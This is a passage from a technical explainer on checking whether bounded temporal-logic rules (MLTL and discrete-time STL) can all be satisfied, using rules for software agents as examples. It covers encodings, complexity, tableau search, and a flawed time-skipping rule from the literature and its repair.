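
refund ∨ X(refund ∨ X(refund ∨ X refund)).

The output is a formula of LTL on finite traces, a variant of LTL with the same operators. If identical parts count only once, its size is at most proportional to the largest interval bound times the number of subformulas. Many parts are identical because X always refers to the next step, so F[0,1000] p is written the same way at every step. For example, G[0,1000] F[0,1000] p yields only about 2,000 different subformulas with time limits.

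A further translation produces a formula in ordinary LTL, which uses infinite traces. The translation adds a proposition, *Tail*, to mark the end of the finite trace. Every X then also requires that *Tail* not be true yet, and the whole formula requires *Tail* to become true eventually.

The last route uses a model checker, a program that searches for a run of a system that violates a given property. Li and colleagues describe a system whose runs are attempts to satisfy the rules, and give nuXmv the property "*Tail* never becomes true". A run that violates this property is a finite trace that satisfies the rules, so the model checker's counterexample is the witness.

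The system's variables record unfinished obligations, such as "a refund within two more steps". At each step, the obligation is either met or carried forward with one fewer step remaining. This avoids some of the duplication that the translation to LTL produces. For example, in F[0,10] a ∧ F[1,11] a, the second part is the first part delayed by one step. The LTL translation builds the same formula twice, whereas the model checker needs only one set of variables for both parts.

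In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the model checker performed best when the intervals stayed below 100, and the first-order encoding with Z3 performed best with longer ones. A plausible reason is that the number of obligations to track grows with the time limits. These translations handle only true-or-false propositions, so they can't be used directly for rules about speeds or payment totals.

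| Method | What it produces for G[0,1000] F[0,1000] p | Numerical conditions | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier-free encoding | 2,001 copies of p, in up to 1,002,001 literals | yes | short horizons |
| First-order encoding | one "for all", one "there exists" and a single p | yes | long time limits with little nesting |
| LTL, on finite or infinite traces | about 2,000 different subformulas | no | reusing an LTL solver when the time limits are short |
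| Model checker | one variable for each of about 2,000 obligations | no | intervals below 100 |

### Why a few digits can cost so much

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the length of the input. Three classes matter here:

- **PSPACE**: problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input.
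- **NEXPTIME**: problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in exponential time.
- **EXPSPACE**: problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. Li and colleagues proved that MLTL satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete, so replacing LTL's unlimited operators with time-limited ones makes the problem harder in the worst case.

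The reason is that time limits are written in decimal or binary. F[0,9] and F[0,9999] differ by three characters, but the first covers ten steps and the second ten thousand. Each extra decimal digit can multiply the horizon by ten, and each extra binary digit can double it, so the horizon can be exponential in the length of the formula. If developers wrote time limits as tally marks, the horizon could not exceed the length of the formula, and the problem would be in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

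The proof that MLTL satisfiability is in NEXPTIME is almost immediate. A satisfiable formula has a witness trace that runs to the horizon, so the trace is at most exponentially long in the size of the formula, and a program can check it subformula by subformula at each time step.

To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NEXPTIME, Li and colleagues use formulas to describe a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Suppose the machine has 1,024 memory cells and runs for 1,024 steps. A trace can record the run as 1,024 consecutive snapshots, with one cell per position, which makes it about a million positions long. To express that the machine runs correctly, the formula must relate each cell to the same cell in the next snapshot, exactly 1,024 positions later. In MLTL, F[1024,1024] expresses this offset with eight digits, while LTL would need 1,024 nested X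 operators. Doubling the machine's size adds at most a few digits to the MLTL formula, so short formulas can describe exponentially long computations.

The problem becomes easier if all intervals start at 0. Li and colleagues proved that it is then PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL, and they report that such formulas are more common in practice. The refund agent's deadline and waiting rules have this form.

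The reason is how much a program must store while it builds a trace one step at a time. If "a refund within 3 steps" and "a refund within 5 steps" are both outstanding, the program only needs to track the tighter deadline, since meeting it also meets the other. One number per subformula is therefore enough. A rule with F[1000,1000] p, "p exactly 1000 steps from now", can create a separate obligation for each of the next 1,000 steps. The program then has to track which of those steps need p, and there are 2^1000 possibilities.

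### Whether numbers make the problem harder

The quantifier-free encoding gives a strong reason to doubt Melani and colleagues' claim that satisfiability for discrete-time STL with bounded operators is EXPSPACE-complete. Zamponi and colleagues repeat the claim as a proven result. If it were right, STL would probably be harder to check than MLTL, because most complexity theorists believe that EXPSPACE is strictly larger than NEXPTIME.

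A program can write out any bounded STL formula step by step, with one extra variable for each subformula at each step. The resulting problem is at most exponentially long, and its numerical conditions are all linear. Given a proposed list of which basic conditions are true at which steps, the program can check that the truth values fit the formula and that the numerical conditions have a common solution. Each basic condition involves only one step, so the program can solve each step separately, and solving linear conditions takes polynomial time. The whole check takes exponential time, which puts satisfiability for bounded STL in NEXPTIME.

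Satisfiability for bounded discrete-time STL is also NEXPTIME-hard. The Turing machine encoding works in STL too, because it needs only G, F and propositions, and STL can represent propositions as numbers. The problem is therefore NEXPTIME-complete, as it is for MLTL. It could also be EXPSPACE-complete only if NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are equal.

Melani and colleagues correctly show that the problem is in EXPSPACE, but their argument that it is as hard as anything in EXPSPACE fails. They place it in EXPSPACE by showing that a tableau search can store one branch at a time, which takes at most exponential memory. This does not rule out a smaller class. For hardness, they rely on a result by Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger about Metric Temporal Logic in discrete time. *Real-Time Logics* (Alur and Henzinger, 1990), an early version of the cited article, states the result for sufficiently expressive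 and concise extensions of PTL, another name for LTL. These logics all have "always" and "until" without time limits, and their traces are infinite. Bounded STL has no operators without time limits and is not an extension of LTL, so the result does not carry over.

A machine with 1,024 memory cells can run for something like 2^1024 steps before it repeats itself. A formula with an unlimited "always" can require every one of those steps to be correct, but a bounded formula of similar length cannot, because its horizon is far shorter than the run.

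In *A Really Temporal Logic*, Alur and Henzinger prove EXPSPACE-completeness for TPTL, another timed extension of LTL, which also has unlimited operators and infinite traces. They observe that when every step is one clock tick, bounded operators are abbreviations for nested X operators. A formula whose temporal operators are all bounded therefore constrains only a fixed number of steps ahead.

The corrected result means that linear numerical conditions do not move the problem into a harder complexity class. A solver may still take longer on a rule about payment totals than on one about propositions, but large time limits cause the exponential growth in the worst case.

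### Continuous time

None of these encodings works directly in continuous time, because there are no steps to copy or count. A signal can change any number of times between two moments, so a short horizon does not limit the length of the signal's description. Li and colleagues cite the known result that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for Metric Interval Temporal Logic (MITL), the continuous-time logic into which Dokhanchi and colleagues translated their STL requirements.

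MITL also forbids intervals that consist of a single point, such as [5,5]. In discrete time, F[5,5] p causes no difficulty because it just means "p after five steps". In continuous time, a formula can use it to link any number of events to others exactly five units later, and so can express far more. Alur and Henzinger show that satisfiability for TPTL becomes undecidable when time is dense (there is always another moment between any two) rather than discrete, which means that no program can give the right answer for every formula.

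They suggest a compromise called the fictitious clock, in which events can happen at any moment but the trace records their times only to the precision of a discrete clock. Several successive states can then have the same clock reading. Software agents' logs are similar, because two tool calls can easily have the same timestamp.

The encodings above have only one state per time step, so if a step lasts a second, two calls within the same second share a state and their order is lost. Shorter steps make this less likely but lengthen the horizon. A six-hour limit covers 21,600 steps of one second or 21.6 million steps of one millisecond. The quantifier-free encoding then needs a thousand times as many copies of each variable. The first-order formula gets only three digits longer, though solving it may still take much longer.

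## Searching for a permitted behaviour with a tableau

A tableau builds a trace one time step at a time instead of giving a solver the whole run at once. The program works out what the rules require at step 0, carries any unfinished obligations to step 1, and continues until it has a complete trace or reaches a contradiction. Where the rules leave a choice, such as paying a refund now or later, the search splits into two branches, so it forms a tree. Melani and colleagues designed the first method of this kind for discrete-time STL with bounded operators. Zamponi and colleagues later found an error in the method's shortcut for jumping over time steps, but the error does not affect the basic version.

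### Nodes and expansion rules

Each node of the tree has a label, which is a set of formulas that must all be true, and a time counter. The root's label contains only the formula to be checked, and its counter is 0. Before the search starts, the program moves every "not" inwards until it stands directly in front of a basic condition, so that ¬G[0,4] a becomes F[0,4] ¬a. It also rewrites STL's "until" in terms of MLTL's. (A negated "until" turns into another operator, "release", which has similar rules.)

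Expansion rules then break the formulas down. For φ ∧ ψ, the program creates one child node with both parts in its label. For φ ∨ ψ, it creates two children, one with φ and one with ψ. The temporal operators have rules that depend on the time:

| Formula | From step a to step b−1 | At step b |
|---|---|---|
| G[a,b] φ | one child: φ and a marked G[a,b] φ | one child: φ |
| F[a,b] φ | two children: φ, or a marked F[a,b] φ | one child: φ |
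| φ U[a,b] ψ | two children: ψ, or φ and a marked φ U[a,b] ψ | one child: ψ |

The other formulas in the label pass to the children unchanged. A mark means that the program has dealt with the operator for the current step but must still satisfy part of the formula later. Without marks, it would expand the same operator at the same step forever. The program cannot postpone anything past step b, so "eventually" and "until" must be satisfied at that step. Melani and colleagues let the program postpone them even at step b and then reject the branch, which gives the same result.

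Intervals in a label refer to steps of the trace, so F[5,8] refund means "a refund at step 5, 6, 7 or 8" whatever the counter's value. When the program expands an operator, it therefore has to shift the intervals of the operators directly inside it. For example, expanding the deadline rule G[0,20](request → F[0,3] refund) at step 5 adds 5 to both ends of the inner interval and gives ¬request ∨ F[5,8] refund. An operator nested inside F would keep its interval as written until the program expanded F.

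Eventually every temporal operator in the label is either marked or starts later, so no expansion rule applies. The program then rejects the branch if the basic conditions in the label contradict each other, and accepts it if they don't and no obligations remain. Otherwise it moves to the next time step by creating a single child whose counter is one higher. This child keeps the temporal operators, without their marks, and drops the basic conditions, which concerned only the previous step. The formula is satisfiable if the program accepts at least one branch, and unsatisfiable if it rejects them all.

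The SMT solver does only the contradiction check. With true-or-false propositions, the program only has to look for some p together with ¬p, but numerical conditions can conflict in less obvious ways. For example, paid + pending > 1000, paid ≤ 400 and pending ≤ 500 cannot all be true, although any two of them can. The solver receives the conditions for one step at a time and doesn't have to handle time, so each query is small. STLSAT sends these queries to Z3 unless every condition only limits the difference between two variables. In that case, it uses a faster routine that looks for a chain of conditions that adds up to an impossibility. For instance, x − y ≤ 3, y − z ≤ −5 and z − x ≤ 1 add up to 0 ≤ −1.

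### A worked example

Zamponi and colleagues illustrate the rules with the formula G[0,4] a ∧ (b U[4,7] ¬a), using MLTL's "until". Suppose a means "a manager's review is pending" and b means "the payment is on hold". The formula then requires the review to be pending from step 0 to step 4 and to be over at some step from 4 to 7. The payment must be on hold from step 4 until the review is over.

| Time | Move | Label after the move |
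|---|---|---|
| 0 | root | G[0,4] a ∧ (b U[4,7] ¬a) |
| 0 | expand ∧ | G[0,4] a, b U[4,7] ¬a |
| 0 | expand G | a, marked G[0,4] a, b U[4,7] ¬a |
| 1 | next time step | G[0,4] a, b U[4,7] ¬a |
| 1 to 3 | expand G and move on, three times | the same labels as before |
| 4 | arrive at step 4 | G[0,4] a, b U[4,7] ¬a |
| 4 | expand G for the last time | a, b U[4,7] ¬a |
| 4 | expand U, first child | a, ¬a (rejected) |
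| 4 | expand U, second child | a, b, marked b U[4,7] ¬a |
| 5 | next time step | b U[4,7] ¬a |
| 5 | expand U, first child | ¬a (accepted) |

Before step 4, "until" is inactive and the program only has to keep the review pending. In the first child at step 4, the review ends, which contradicts *a*. In the second child, the payment stays on hold and the end of the review is postponed. By step 5, *G* no longer applies, so the review can end. Another branch continues the review past step 5, but the program can stop because one accepted branch is enough.

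The labels at steps 1, 2 and 3 repeat those at step 0. When intervals span thousands of steps, most of the tree is repetition like this, so both groups added a rule for jumping over time steps.

### Why the search ends and why its answer is right

The tree is always finite. The program can make only finitely many expansions at any time step, because each one replaces a formula with simpler or marked ones. Each expansion creates at most two children. The number of time steps is also limited, because no interval in any label can end after the horizon of the original formula. In the deadline rule, for example, the program expands G for the last time at step 20, which shifts the inner interval to [20,23]. The rule's horizon is 23, so nothing is left to carry forward after step 23, and every branch has ended in acceptance or rejection.

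Melani and colleagues call a checking method sound if it accepts a branch only when the formula is satisfiable, and complete if it finds an accepted branch for every satisfiable formula. They prove both properties for the basic tableau, and the proofs rely on the expansion rules matching the meanings of the operators exactly. For instance, between steps a and b−1, F[a,b] φ is true if and only if φ is true now or the obligation can still be met from the next step on.

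To prove soundness, take an accepted branch and, for each time step, choose values that satisfy the basic conditions in force there. Then work back from the end of the branch to the root. Whenever the formulas in a child's label are true, the formula they replaced in the parent's label is also true. The original formula, at the root, is therefore true.

To prove completeness, suppose that some trace satisfies the formula. At each fork in the tree, at least one child has a label that is true of the trace, so there is a path down from the root whose labels are all true of it. The program cannot reject any node on this path, because the trace satisfies all the basic conditions there. Since the tree is finite, the path must end in acceptance. Therefore, if the program rejects every branch, no trace satisfies the formula. This holds whatever order the program uses to expand formulas and explore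 branches.

### The ancestor of the method, and what time limits change

Melani and colleagues based their method on a tableau for LTL that Reynolds introduced in *A New Rule for LTL Tableaux* (2016). Most earlier tableaux for LTL build a graph in which each set of formulas appears at most once, then remove, in a second pass, nodes that cannot be part of a permitted behaviour. With Reynolds's tableau, a program decides each branch while building it, using only that branch's labels. Different processors can therefore search different branches without communicating. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016), the longer technical report, lists this among the method's new features. On 3,723 standard test formulas, an implementation of Reynolds's tableau was about as fast as five leading LTL tools and used much less memory.

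The expansion rules are almost the same as for bounded formulas. For φ U ψ, one child has ψ, and the other has φ and X(φ U ψ), which postpones the "until" to the next step. Unlike a branch for a bounded formula, a branch for an LTL formula may never end, so Reynolds adds two rules.

The LOOP rule is for formulas such as G p, which requires p at every step of an infinite trace and so always leaves something to satisfy. It accepts a branch when a label recurs and everything the label requires to happen eventually has happened in between. The trace then repeats that stretch forever. The PRUNE rule is for formulas such as G(p ∧ q) ∧ F ¬p, which are unsatisfiable even though a branch can keep postponing ¬p without a contradiction at any step. It rejects a branch when the same label appears for the third time and the second round has fulfilled none of these eventual requirements that the first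 had not. A formula of length n allows at most 2^(4n) different labels, so a branch that keeps growing must repeat labels until one of the rules ends it. Most of Reynolds's paper is a proof that PRUNE never rejects all the branches of a satisfiable formula.

Bounded operators make both rules unnecessary. In G[0,20](p ∧ q) ∧ F[0,20] ¬p, the program can postpone ¬p twenty times, but at step 20 it must add ¬p to the label, which contradicts p. But branches can be much longer with bounded operators. Reynolds's program accepts G p as soon as the first label recurs, whereas the basic tableau for G[0,1000000] p has to go through a million and one time steps.

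Finite traces alone would not have the same effect as time limits. For LTL on finite traces, Geatti, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *SAT Meets Tableaux for Linear Temporal Logic Satisfiability*, remove LOOP and let the program reject a branch the first time a label repeats, because anything the branch could do after the repetition it could have done before. This relies on there being finitely many labels, which may not hold with richer data. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) adapts Reynolds's tableau to a logic with numbers and other data, but the result is only a semi-decision procedure, which finds a trace if there is one but may run forever if there isn't. *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (2023) adds a pruning rule, but applying it requires testing whether one set of data conditions implies another, and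 for some kinds of data no program can always do that. Bounded STL avoids this problem because the deadline ends the branch whatever the numbers are.

Geatti and colleagues also point out that early implementations of Reynolds's tableau did most of their work trying ordinary "or" choices one after another. Their tool, BLACK, instead describes all branches up to a certain depth in one formula, passes it to a SAT solver (a program specialised in true-or-false constraints), and increases the depth until there is an answer. The tableau for bounded STL also splits at every "or", so rules with many alternatives are likely to be hard for it too.

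### Reading a witness off an accepted branch

An accepted branch contains everything needed for a witness. For each time step, the program takes the last node before it moved on and asks the solver for values that satisfy the basic conditions in that node's label. In the example with the manager's review, this gives:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| review pending (a) | true | true | true | true | true | false |
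| payment on hold (b) | any | any | any | any | true | any |

"Any" means the branch places no condition on the variable at that step. With STL's "until", the payment would have to be on hold at all six steps.

A developer can confirm a "consistent" verdict by checking the witness against the original rules. An "inconsistent" verdict is harder to confirm because it depends on the program having correctly rejected every branch.

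The witness also depends on which alternatives the program tries first. Expanding the deadline rule produces a choice at every step between "no request" and "a refund within three steps". A program that always tries "no request" first will return the vacuous witness discussed earlier, in which nobody asks for a refund. The witness can also contain odd numerical values, because each basic condition concerns a single step. For example, the solver may choose a flow of 60 litres per minute at one step and 0 at the next, even if no real valve closes that quickly.

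### Collecting an unsatisfiable core from rejected branches

After rejecting every branch, STLSAT can identify which rules caused the contradictions. It treats the input as a list of rules joined by ∧ and records which rule each basic condition came from. Whenever the solver rejects a node, it reports a set of conditions in the label that contradict each other. STLSAT collects these sets from all rejected nodes and returns the rules the conditions came from.

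The returned rules contradict each other even without the other rules. Suppose some trace obeyed all the returned rules. We could follow it down the tree as in the completeness proof, choosing children that are true of the trace for formulas from the returned rules and any child for formulas from the other rules. The path would end at a rejected node, because every branch ends at one. The conflicting conditions at that node all come from the returned rules, so the trace would have to satisfy contradictory conditions, which is impossible.

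The core can still contain rules that are not needed. Take three rules about an agent's payments:

- G[0,1](pay ≤ 100)
- F[0,1](pay ≥ 500)
- G[0,0](pay ≤ 200)

The first two rules are enough for a contradiction. But if the program tries a payment of at least 500 at step 0, the payment conflicts with both upper limits, and the solver may happen to report the limit of 200. At step 1 only the limit of 100 applies, so the solver reports that one, and the core then contains all three rules. Zamponi and colleagues leave reducing cores to future work. A developer can instead remove one rule from the core at a time and repeat the check, which takes one query per rule. If the remaining rules are still inconsistent, the removed rule was not needed.

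### The irrigation conflict, proved by hand

The three irrigation rules from earlier are a good test of these ideas because their conflict is hard to see but has a short proof. As before, f is the flow of water in litres per minute.

- Watering rule: G[0,100] F[10,40](f ≥ 50)
- Drying rule: G[0,120](f ≥ 50 → F[0,10] G[0,30](f < 5))
- Flood rule: G[0,120](f < 100)

The drying rule requires a dry period of 31 steps soon after each watering. The watering rule requires a flow of at least 50 in every window of 31 steps, from the first window (steps 10 to 40) to the last (steps 110 to 140). The rules conflict because a dry period must fill one of these windows exactly.

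To prove this, suppose that a signal obeys both rules. The first watering window requires the flow to be at least 50 at some step s from 10 to 40. A dry period then starts at some step d from s to s+10 and lasts until step d+30. Since d is between 10 and 50, one of the watering windows also runs from step d to step d+30, so the flow would have to reach 50 during the dry period, which is impossible.

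The proof uses only the watering and drying rules, so these two conflict even without the flood rule. A constant flow of 60 satisfies the watering and flood rules, and a constant flow of 0 satisfies the drying and flood rules. The watering and drying rules are therefore the only smallest core.

One branch of the tableau shows the same conflict. Suppose that the program lets the water flow at step 10. The drying rule then adds F[10,20] G[0,30](f < 5) to the label. Starting the dry period at step 10 fails immediately, so the program postpones it to step 11, where it becomes G[11,41](f < 5). The label also still contains F[11,41](f ≥ 50), which the program added when it expanded the watering rule at step 1. The program can postpone this obligation at every step from 11 to 40, but at step 41 it must add f ≥ 50 to a label that already contains f < 5, and the solver reports the contradiction. The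 program must also reject every other branch, and there are many, because the watering rule adds a new obligation at each step and the drying rule adds a new choice. The hand proof is short because it examines only the one window needed to show the contradiction.

Shortening the dry period by one step, from G[0,30] to G[0,29], resolves the conflict. The flow then has to stay below 5 for only 30 steps. Let the flow be 60 at steps 0, 31, 62, 93 and 124, and 0 at all other steps. Any 31 consecutive steps up to step 140 include one of these five, so the watering rule holds. Thirty dry steps follow each watering, so the drying rule holds, and the flow never reaches 100.

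However, the repaired rules leave no slack in the timing. While the watering rule is in force, the flow must be at least 50 in the steps immediately before and after each required dry period. A controller that started watering one step late would break the watering rule, so a developer might prefer to shorten the dry period further.

Giving the controller more time before the dry period has to start is a less obvious and worse repair. Replacing F[0,10] with F[0,70] leaves the rules inconsistent, because the dry period would still have to start by step 110, and a watering window starts at every step from 10 to 110. F[0,71] makes the rules consistent, but only because the controller can wait until the last watering window has begun. It can water at steps 40, 71, 102 and 110, and then leave the field dry from step 111 to step 141. This satisfies the formulas, but the field gets no 31-step dry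 period between step 40 and step 110, which the engineers presumably didn't want.

Melani and colleagues' main example, a pair of rules for a railway system, contains the same kind of conflict:

G[3,50] F[5,20](a ≥ 80)
G[10,60](a ≥ 80 → G[20,40](a < 60))

The first rule requires an angle a to reach 80 within every window of 16 steps from step 8 to step 70. The second requires the angle to stay below 60 for 21 steps, starting 20 steps after it reaches 80. Melani and colleagues prove that these rules conflict by rewriting the formulas several times, but it is quicker to compare the time windows. The angle reaches 80 at some step s from 10 to 25, so it must be below 60 from step s+20 to step s+40. One of the 16-step windows starts at s+20 and lies inside that period, so the angle cannot reach 80 in that window, which breaks the first rule.

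Rules for software agents can easily clash in this way. One team may require an agent to query a payment service at least once in every ten steps, to detect outages, while another forbids further queries for ten steps after each query, to limit the load. Each rule is sensible, but the agent cannot follow both for long.

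## Skipping time steps, and the error in the first published rule

With long intervals, the basic tableau repeats itself because it moves forward one time step at a time even when nothing changes. Melani and colleagues therefore added a rule that lets the program jump over repeated steps. The rule cut the time for one set of powertrain requirements from 93 seconds to about one second, but some of the jumps were too long.

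### Jumping to the next time limit

Melani and colleagues introduce the idea with the formula

G[0,10](x > 5) ∧ F[0,11](x < 0).

The formula requires x to stay above 5 through step 10 and to fall below 0 at some step no later than 11. At step 0, the program can either require x < 0 immediately, which contradicts x > 5, or postpone that requirement. The options and their results would be the same at steps 1 to 9. Nothing changes until step 10, when the interval of G (the "always" operator) ends, so the program can skip directly from step 0 to step 10.

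| Step | Option for F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x < 0 now | rejected, because x > 5 |
| 0 | postpone | jump to step 10 |
| 10 | x < 0 now | rejected, because x > 5 |
| 10 | postpone | move to step 11 |
| 11 | x < 0 now | accepted, because G has ended |

To produce a witness, the program fills in the skipped steps by repeating the values from the step before the jump. Here x could be 6 at steps 0 to 10 and −1 at step 11.

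Time steps are harder to skip when operators are nested. In G[0,10] F[0,1] p, the outer operator creates a new obligation at every step: F[0,1] p at step 0, F[1,2] p at step 1, and so on. The labels differ only in their intervals, which move forward at each step. In this example, Melani and colleagues let the program jump from step 1 to step 10 and change the pending F[1,2] p to F[10,11] p.

Call an obligation *renewed* if it came from an outer operator that is still creating new copies of it, as F[1,2] p did. The 2025 rule then has three parts:

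- **When to jump.** The program looks at each operator that is under way and is not itself renewed. The operator must not be at its last step. It must also have been running long enough for the first obligation it created to expire, which the program calculates from the upper limit of the operator directly inside. Otherwise the program moves ahead by one step.
- **Where to land.** The program jumps to the next step at which an operator that is not renewed starts or ends.
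- **What to carry over.** Renewed obligations have both ends of their intervals moved forward by the length of the jump. All other unfinished operators keep their intervals.

### A false "consistent"

Zamponi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original tableau, discovered that this rule can give wrong answers in both directions. They show that the program accepts the following formula, although no trace satisfies it:

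G[0,5](p ∨ G[2,2] p) ∧ G[3,5] q.

Here p and q are conditions that cannot both be true, such as x ≥ 0 and x < 0. Suppose p means that an agent makes a backup and q means that it doesn't. For every step from 0 to 5, the first part requires a backup either at that step or exactly two steps later. The second part forbids backups from step 3 to step 5. For step 3, the first part therefore requires a backup at step 3 or step 5, but the second part forbids both.

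The first part of the formula is an ordinary "if … then" rule: if there is no backup now, there must be one two steps from now. The refund agent's waiting rule, "after a request, no refund for the next 4 steps", has the same structure, with an "always" inside a conditional inside another "always".

With the 2025 rule, the search goes wrong at step 3. The program can choose a backup at steps 0, 1 and 2, so no obligations are pending when it reaches step 3. There, q rules out an immediate backup, and the program adds the obligation G[5,5] p. Both outer operators end at step 5, so the program jumps to that step. Because G[0,5] is still running, the program treats G[5,5] p as renewed and adds 2 to both ends of its interval, which gives G[7,7] p. The backup due at step 5 is now due at step 7, when nothing forbids it. At step 5 the program again chooses the delayed option, which adds the same obligation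 for step 7, and then accepts the branch.

If the program had moved one step at a time, it would have reached step 5 with two obligations: a backup at step 5 (from step 3) and a backup at step 6 (from step 4). The first would have contradicted q immediately.

Moving the intervals forward works only if the label contains a full set of copies. Suppose the program had chosen the delayed option at steps 1, 2 and 3. The label at step 3 would require backups at steps 3, 4 and 5. Adding 2 to each gives steps 5, 6 and 7, which are the backups that choosing the delayed option at steps 3, 4 and 5 would require. In fact, the program had chosen immediate backups at steps 1 and 2, so the label contained only one copy before the jump and only one after it.

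The published soundness proof has a gap. One of its lemmas is that if the formulas in a label are satisfiable together, some branch settles into the repeating pattern with all the copies present. The proof then applies the lemma to the branch the program accepted, which may be a different one.

Deeper nesting causes a related failure. Zamponi and colleagues give this formula, with MLTL's "until":

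(G[0,0] G[5,5] a) U[0,4] (G[5,5] ¬c) ∧ G[5,8] c ∧ G[8,8] ¬a.

The right-hand side of "until" requires *c* to be false five steps later. Since *c* must be true from step 5 to step 8, the right-hand side can hold only at step 4, which makes *c* false at step 9. The left-hand side must then hold from step 0 to step 3. It requires *a* to be true five steps later, so *a* must be true from step 5 to step 8. But the last part of the formula requires *a* to be false at step 8.

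The 2025 rule checks only the operator directly inside "until", which is G[0,0]. That operator's upper limit is 0, so the rule requires no further waiting and the program jumps from step 0 to step 4. The program therefore never adds step 3's obligation that *a* be true at step 8, and it accepts the formula.

### A false "contradictory"

The rule can also make the program skip the only steps at which an obligation can be met. Zamponi and colleagues use the formula

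a U[0,10] (b ∧ G[20,30] c) ∧ G[0,27] ¬c ∧ G[10,10] ¬b.

Suppose an agent must keep using an old database (a) until it migrates to a new one (b), which it must do by step 10. Auditors must be on duty (c) from 20 to 30 steps after the migration. The auditors are away through step 27, and the agent is not allowed to migrate at step 10.

If the agent migrates at step s, the auditors must be on duty from step s + 20. They are not available before step 28, so s must be at least 8. Step 10 is ruled out, which leaves steps 8 and 9. The rules are consistent because the agent can satisfy them all, for example by using the old database from step 0 to step 7 and migrating at step 8, with auditors on duty from step 28 to step 38.

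With the 2025 rule, the program first tries a migration at step 0. This fails because the auditors would have to start at step 20. The program then postpones the migration and skips to step 10, the next step at which an operator starts or ends, without trying steps 8 and 9. At step 10 the agent is both required and forbidden to migrate, so the program rejects the last branch and reports a contradiction.

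In the example with x > 5 and x < 0, waiting until step 9 would not have helped, because the reason for the failure at step 0 was still there. In the migration example, the reason disappears at step 8, although no interval in the formula starts or ends at that step. The auditors are available from step 28 and the agent needs them 20 steps after migrating, so combining the two intervals gives 28 − 20 = 8.

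The published completeness proof does not account for this. It relies on the claim that if the agent could meet an obligation at a skipped step, it could also have met it before the jump. The proof supports this claim by showing that meeting the obligation earlier causes no contradiction up to the start of the jump. But migrating at step 0 instead of step 8 causes a contradiction at step 20, after the jump begins.

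### The repaired rule

The new rule by Zamponi and colleagues uses *validity intervals*, which record when each basic condition in a formula could appear during the search. The program computes them from the inside of the formula outwards:

- A basic condition starts with the interval [0,0].
- The connectives ¬, ∧ and ∨ leave the intervals unchanged.
- G[a,b] and F[a,b] add a to the start of each interval inside them and b to the end.
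- φ U[a,b] ψ, with MLTL's "until", does the same for the conditions in ψ. For those in φ it adds only b − 1 to the end, because φ need not hold at the step where ψ becomes true.

In the backup example, the first p has the validity interval [0,5], the second p has [2,7], and q has [3,5]. Zamponi and colleagues prove that a copy of a condition inside a temporal operator can appear in the tableau only within its validity interval. Two conditions whose intervals don't overlap therefore can't contradict each other.

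Before jumping, the program looks for the next step at which an operator starts or ends, much as before. It can ignore some of the operators that an outer operator is still renewing. The step it finds limits how far it can jump.

A second limit is needed for soundness, because a postponed operator can still impose conditions in the meantime. G φ requires φ at every step, and φ U ψ requires φ for as long as ψ is postponed. The program works out when the conditions in φ could appear if it required φ at the current step, and compares these times with the validity intervals of the other conditions in the label. If any of them overlap, it cannot jump. If a condition in φ can appear no later than step r and another condition no earlier than a later step l, the jump can cover at most l − r steps. A longer jump could pass over a step at which both conditions apply. A condition may overlap with later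 copies of itself, since it cannot contradict itself.

The completeness guard applies to goals that the program is postponing, such as the migration. It checks when the conditions in a goal would appear if the program met the goal now. If these times overlap with the validity intervals of conditions that could obstruct the goal, waiting might remove the obstruction, so the program is allowed to move ahead by only one step.

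After a jump, unfinished obligations keep their original intervals, so a backup due at step 5 can no longer become due at step 7.

The table applies the repaired rule to the formulas above and to the previous section's example, in which a manager's review ends while a payment is on hold.

| Formula | At step | Conditions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| manager's review | 0 | review pending at step 0; review over from step 4 at the earliest | jump to step 4 |
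| backups | 3 | delayed backup at step 5; no backup at steps 3 to 5 | one step |
| nested "until" | 0 | *a* true at step 5; *a* false at step 8 | at most three steps |
| migration | any step t from 0 to 7 | auditors on duty from t + 20 to t + 30; auditors away at steps 0 to 27 | one step |
| x > 5 and x < 0 | any step t from 0 to 10 | x > 5 at step t; x < 0 possible at steps 0 to 11 | one step |

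In the last row's example, jumping from step 0 to step 10 was safe, but the repaired rule never allows a jump there. The rule compares the times at which conditions can appear and doesn't check whether a clash would persist through the skipped steps.

STLSAT can recover some of the lost jumps by ignoring overlaps between conditions that share no variable, such as a limit on speed and a limit on payments, because they cannot contradict each other directly. Longer chains of conditions can also be contradictory, as in x > y, y > z and z > x, but the conditions in such a chain are linked by shared variables, so the comparison still finds an overlap. This refinement doesn't help with x > 5 and x < 0, which share x.

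### Proofs on paper and in Lean

Zamponi and colleagues prove by hand that the tableau with the repaired rule has an accepted branch exactly when the basic tableau has one. The soundness and completeness proofs for the basic tableau do not rely on jumps and remain valid, so the new method is also sound and complete.

To prove soundness, suppose that the program jumps and later accepts a branch. The basic tableau has a branch that goes through the skipped steps and postpones everything it can. This branch has to satisfy some extra conditions on the way, but none of them contradicts another condition in the label. If an extra condition's possible times end before the other condition's begin, the limit on the jump keeps the two apart. If they begin after the other condition's end, each further step of delay moves them further away. The basic branch therefore reaches the end of the jump with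 the same obligations and can continue to acceptance.

To prove completeness, suppose that the basic tableau has an accepted branch that meets a goal at a skipped step. The program tried to meet this goal before jumping. If that attempt failed because the goal clashed with another requirement, then the two have conditions that can appear at the same step. Their intervals overlap, so the guard would have prevented the jump. Otherwise, the attempt failed because of a contradiction within the goal itself or among the other requirements. Waiting would not remove such a contradiction, so the attempt at the skipped step would have failed too.

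These arguments are more careful than the earlier ones, but the faulty first rule also came with proofs of soundness and completeness, which Melani and colleagues published in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*. Zamponi and colleagues therefore had good reason to go beyond handwritten proofs. With help from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol, they formalised the correctness argument in Lean 4, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof.

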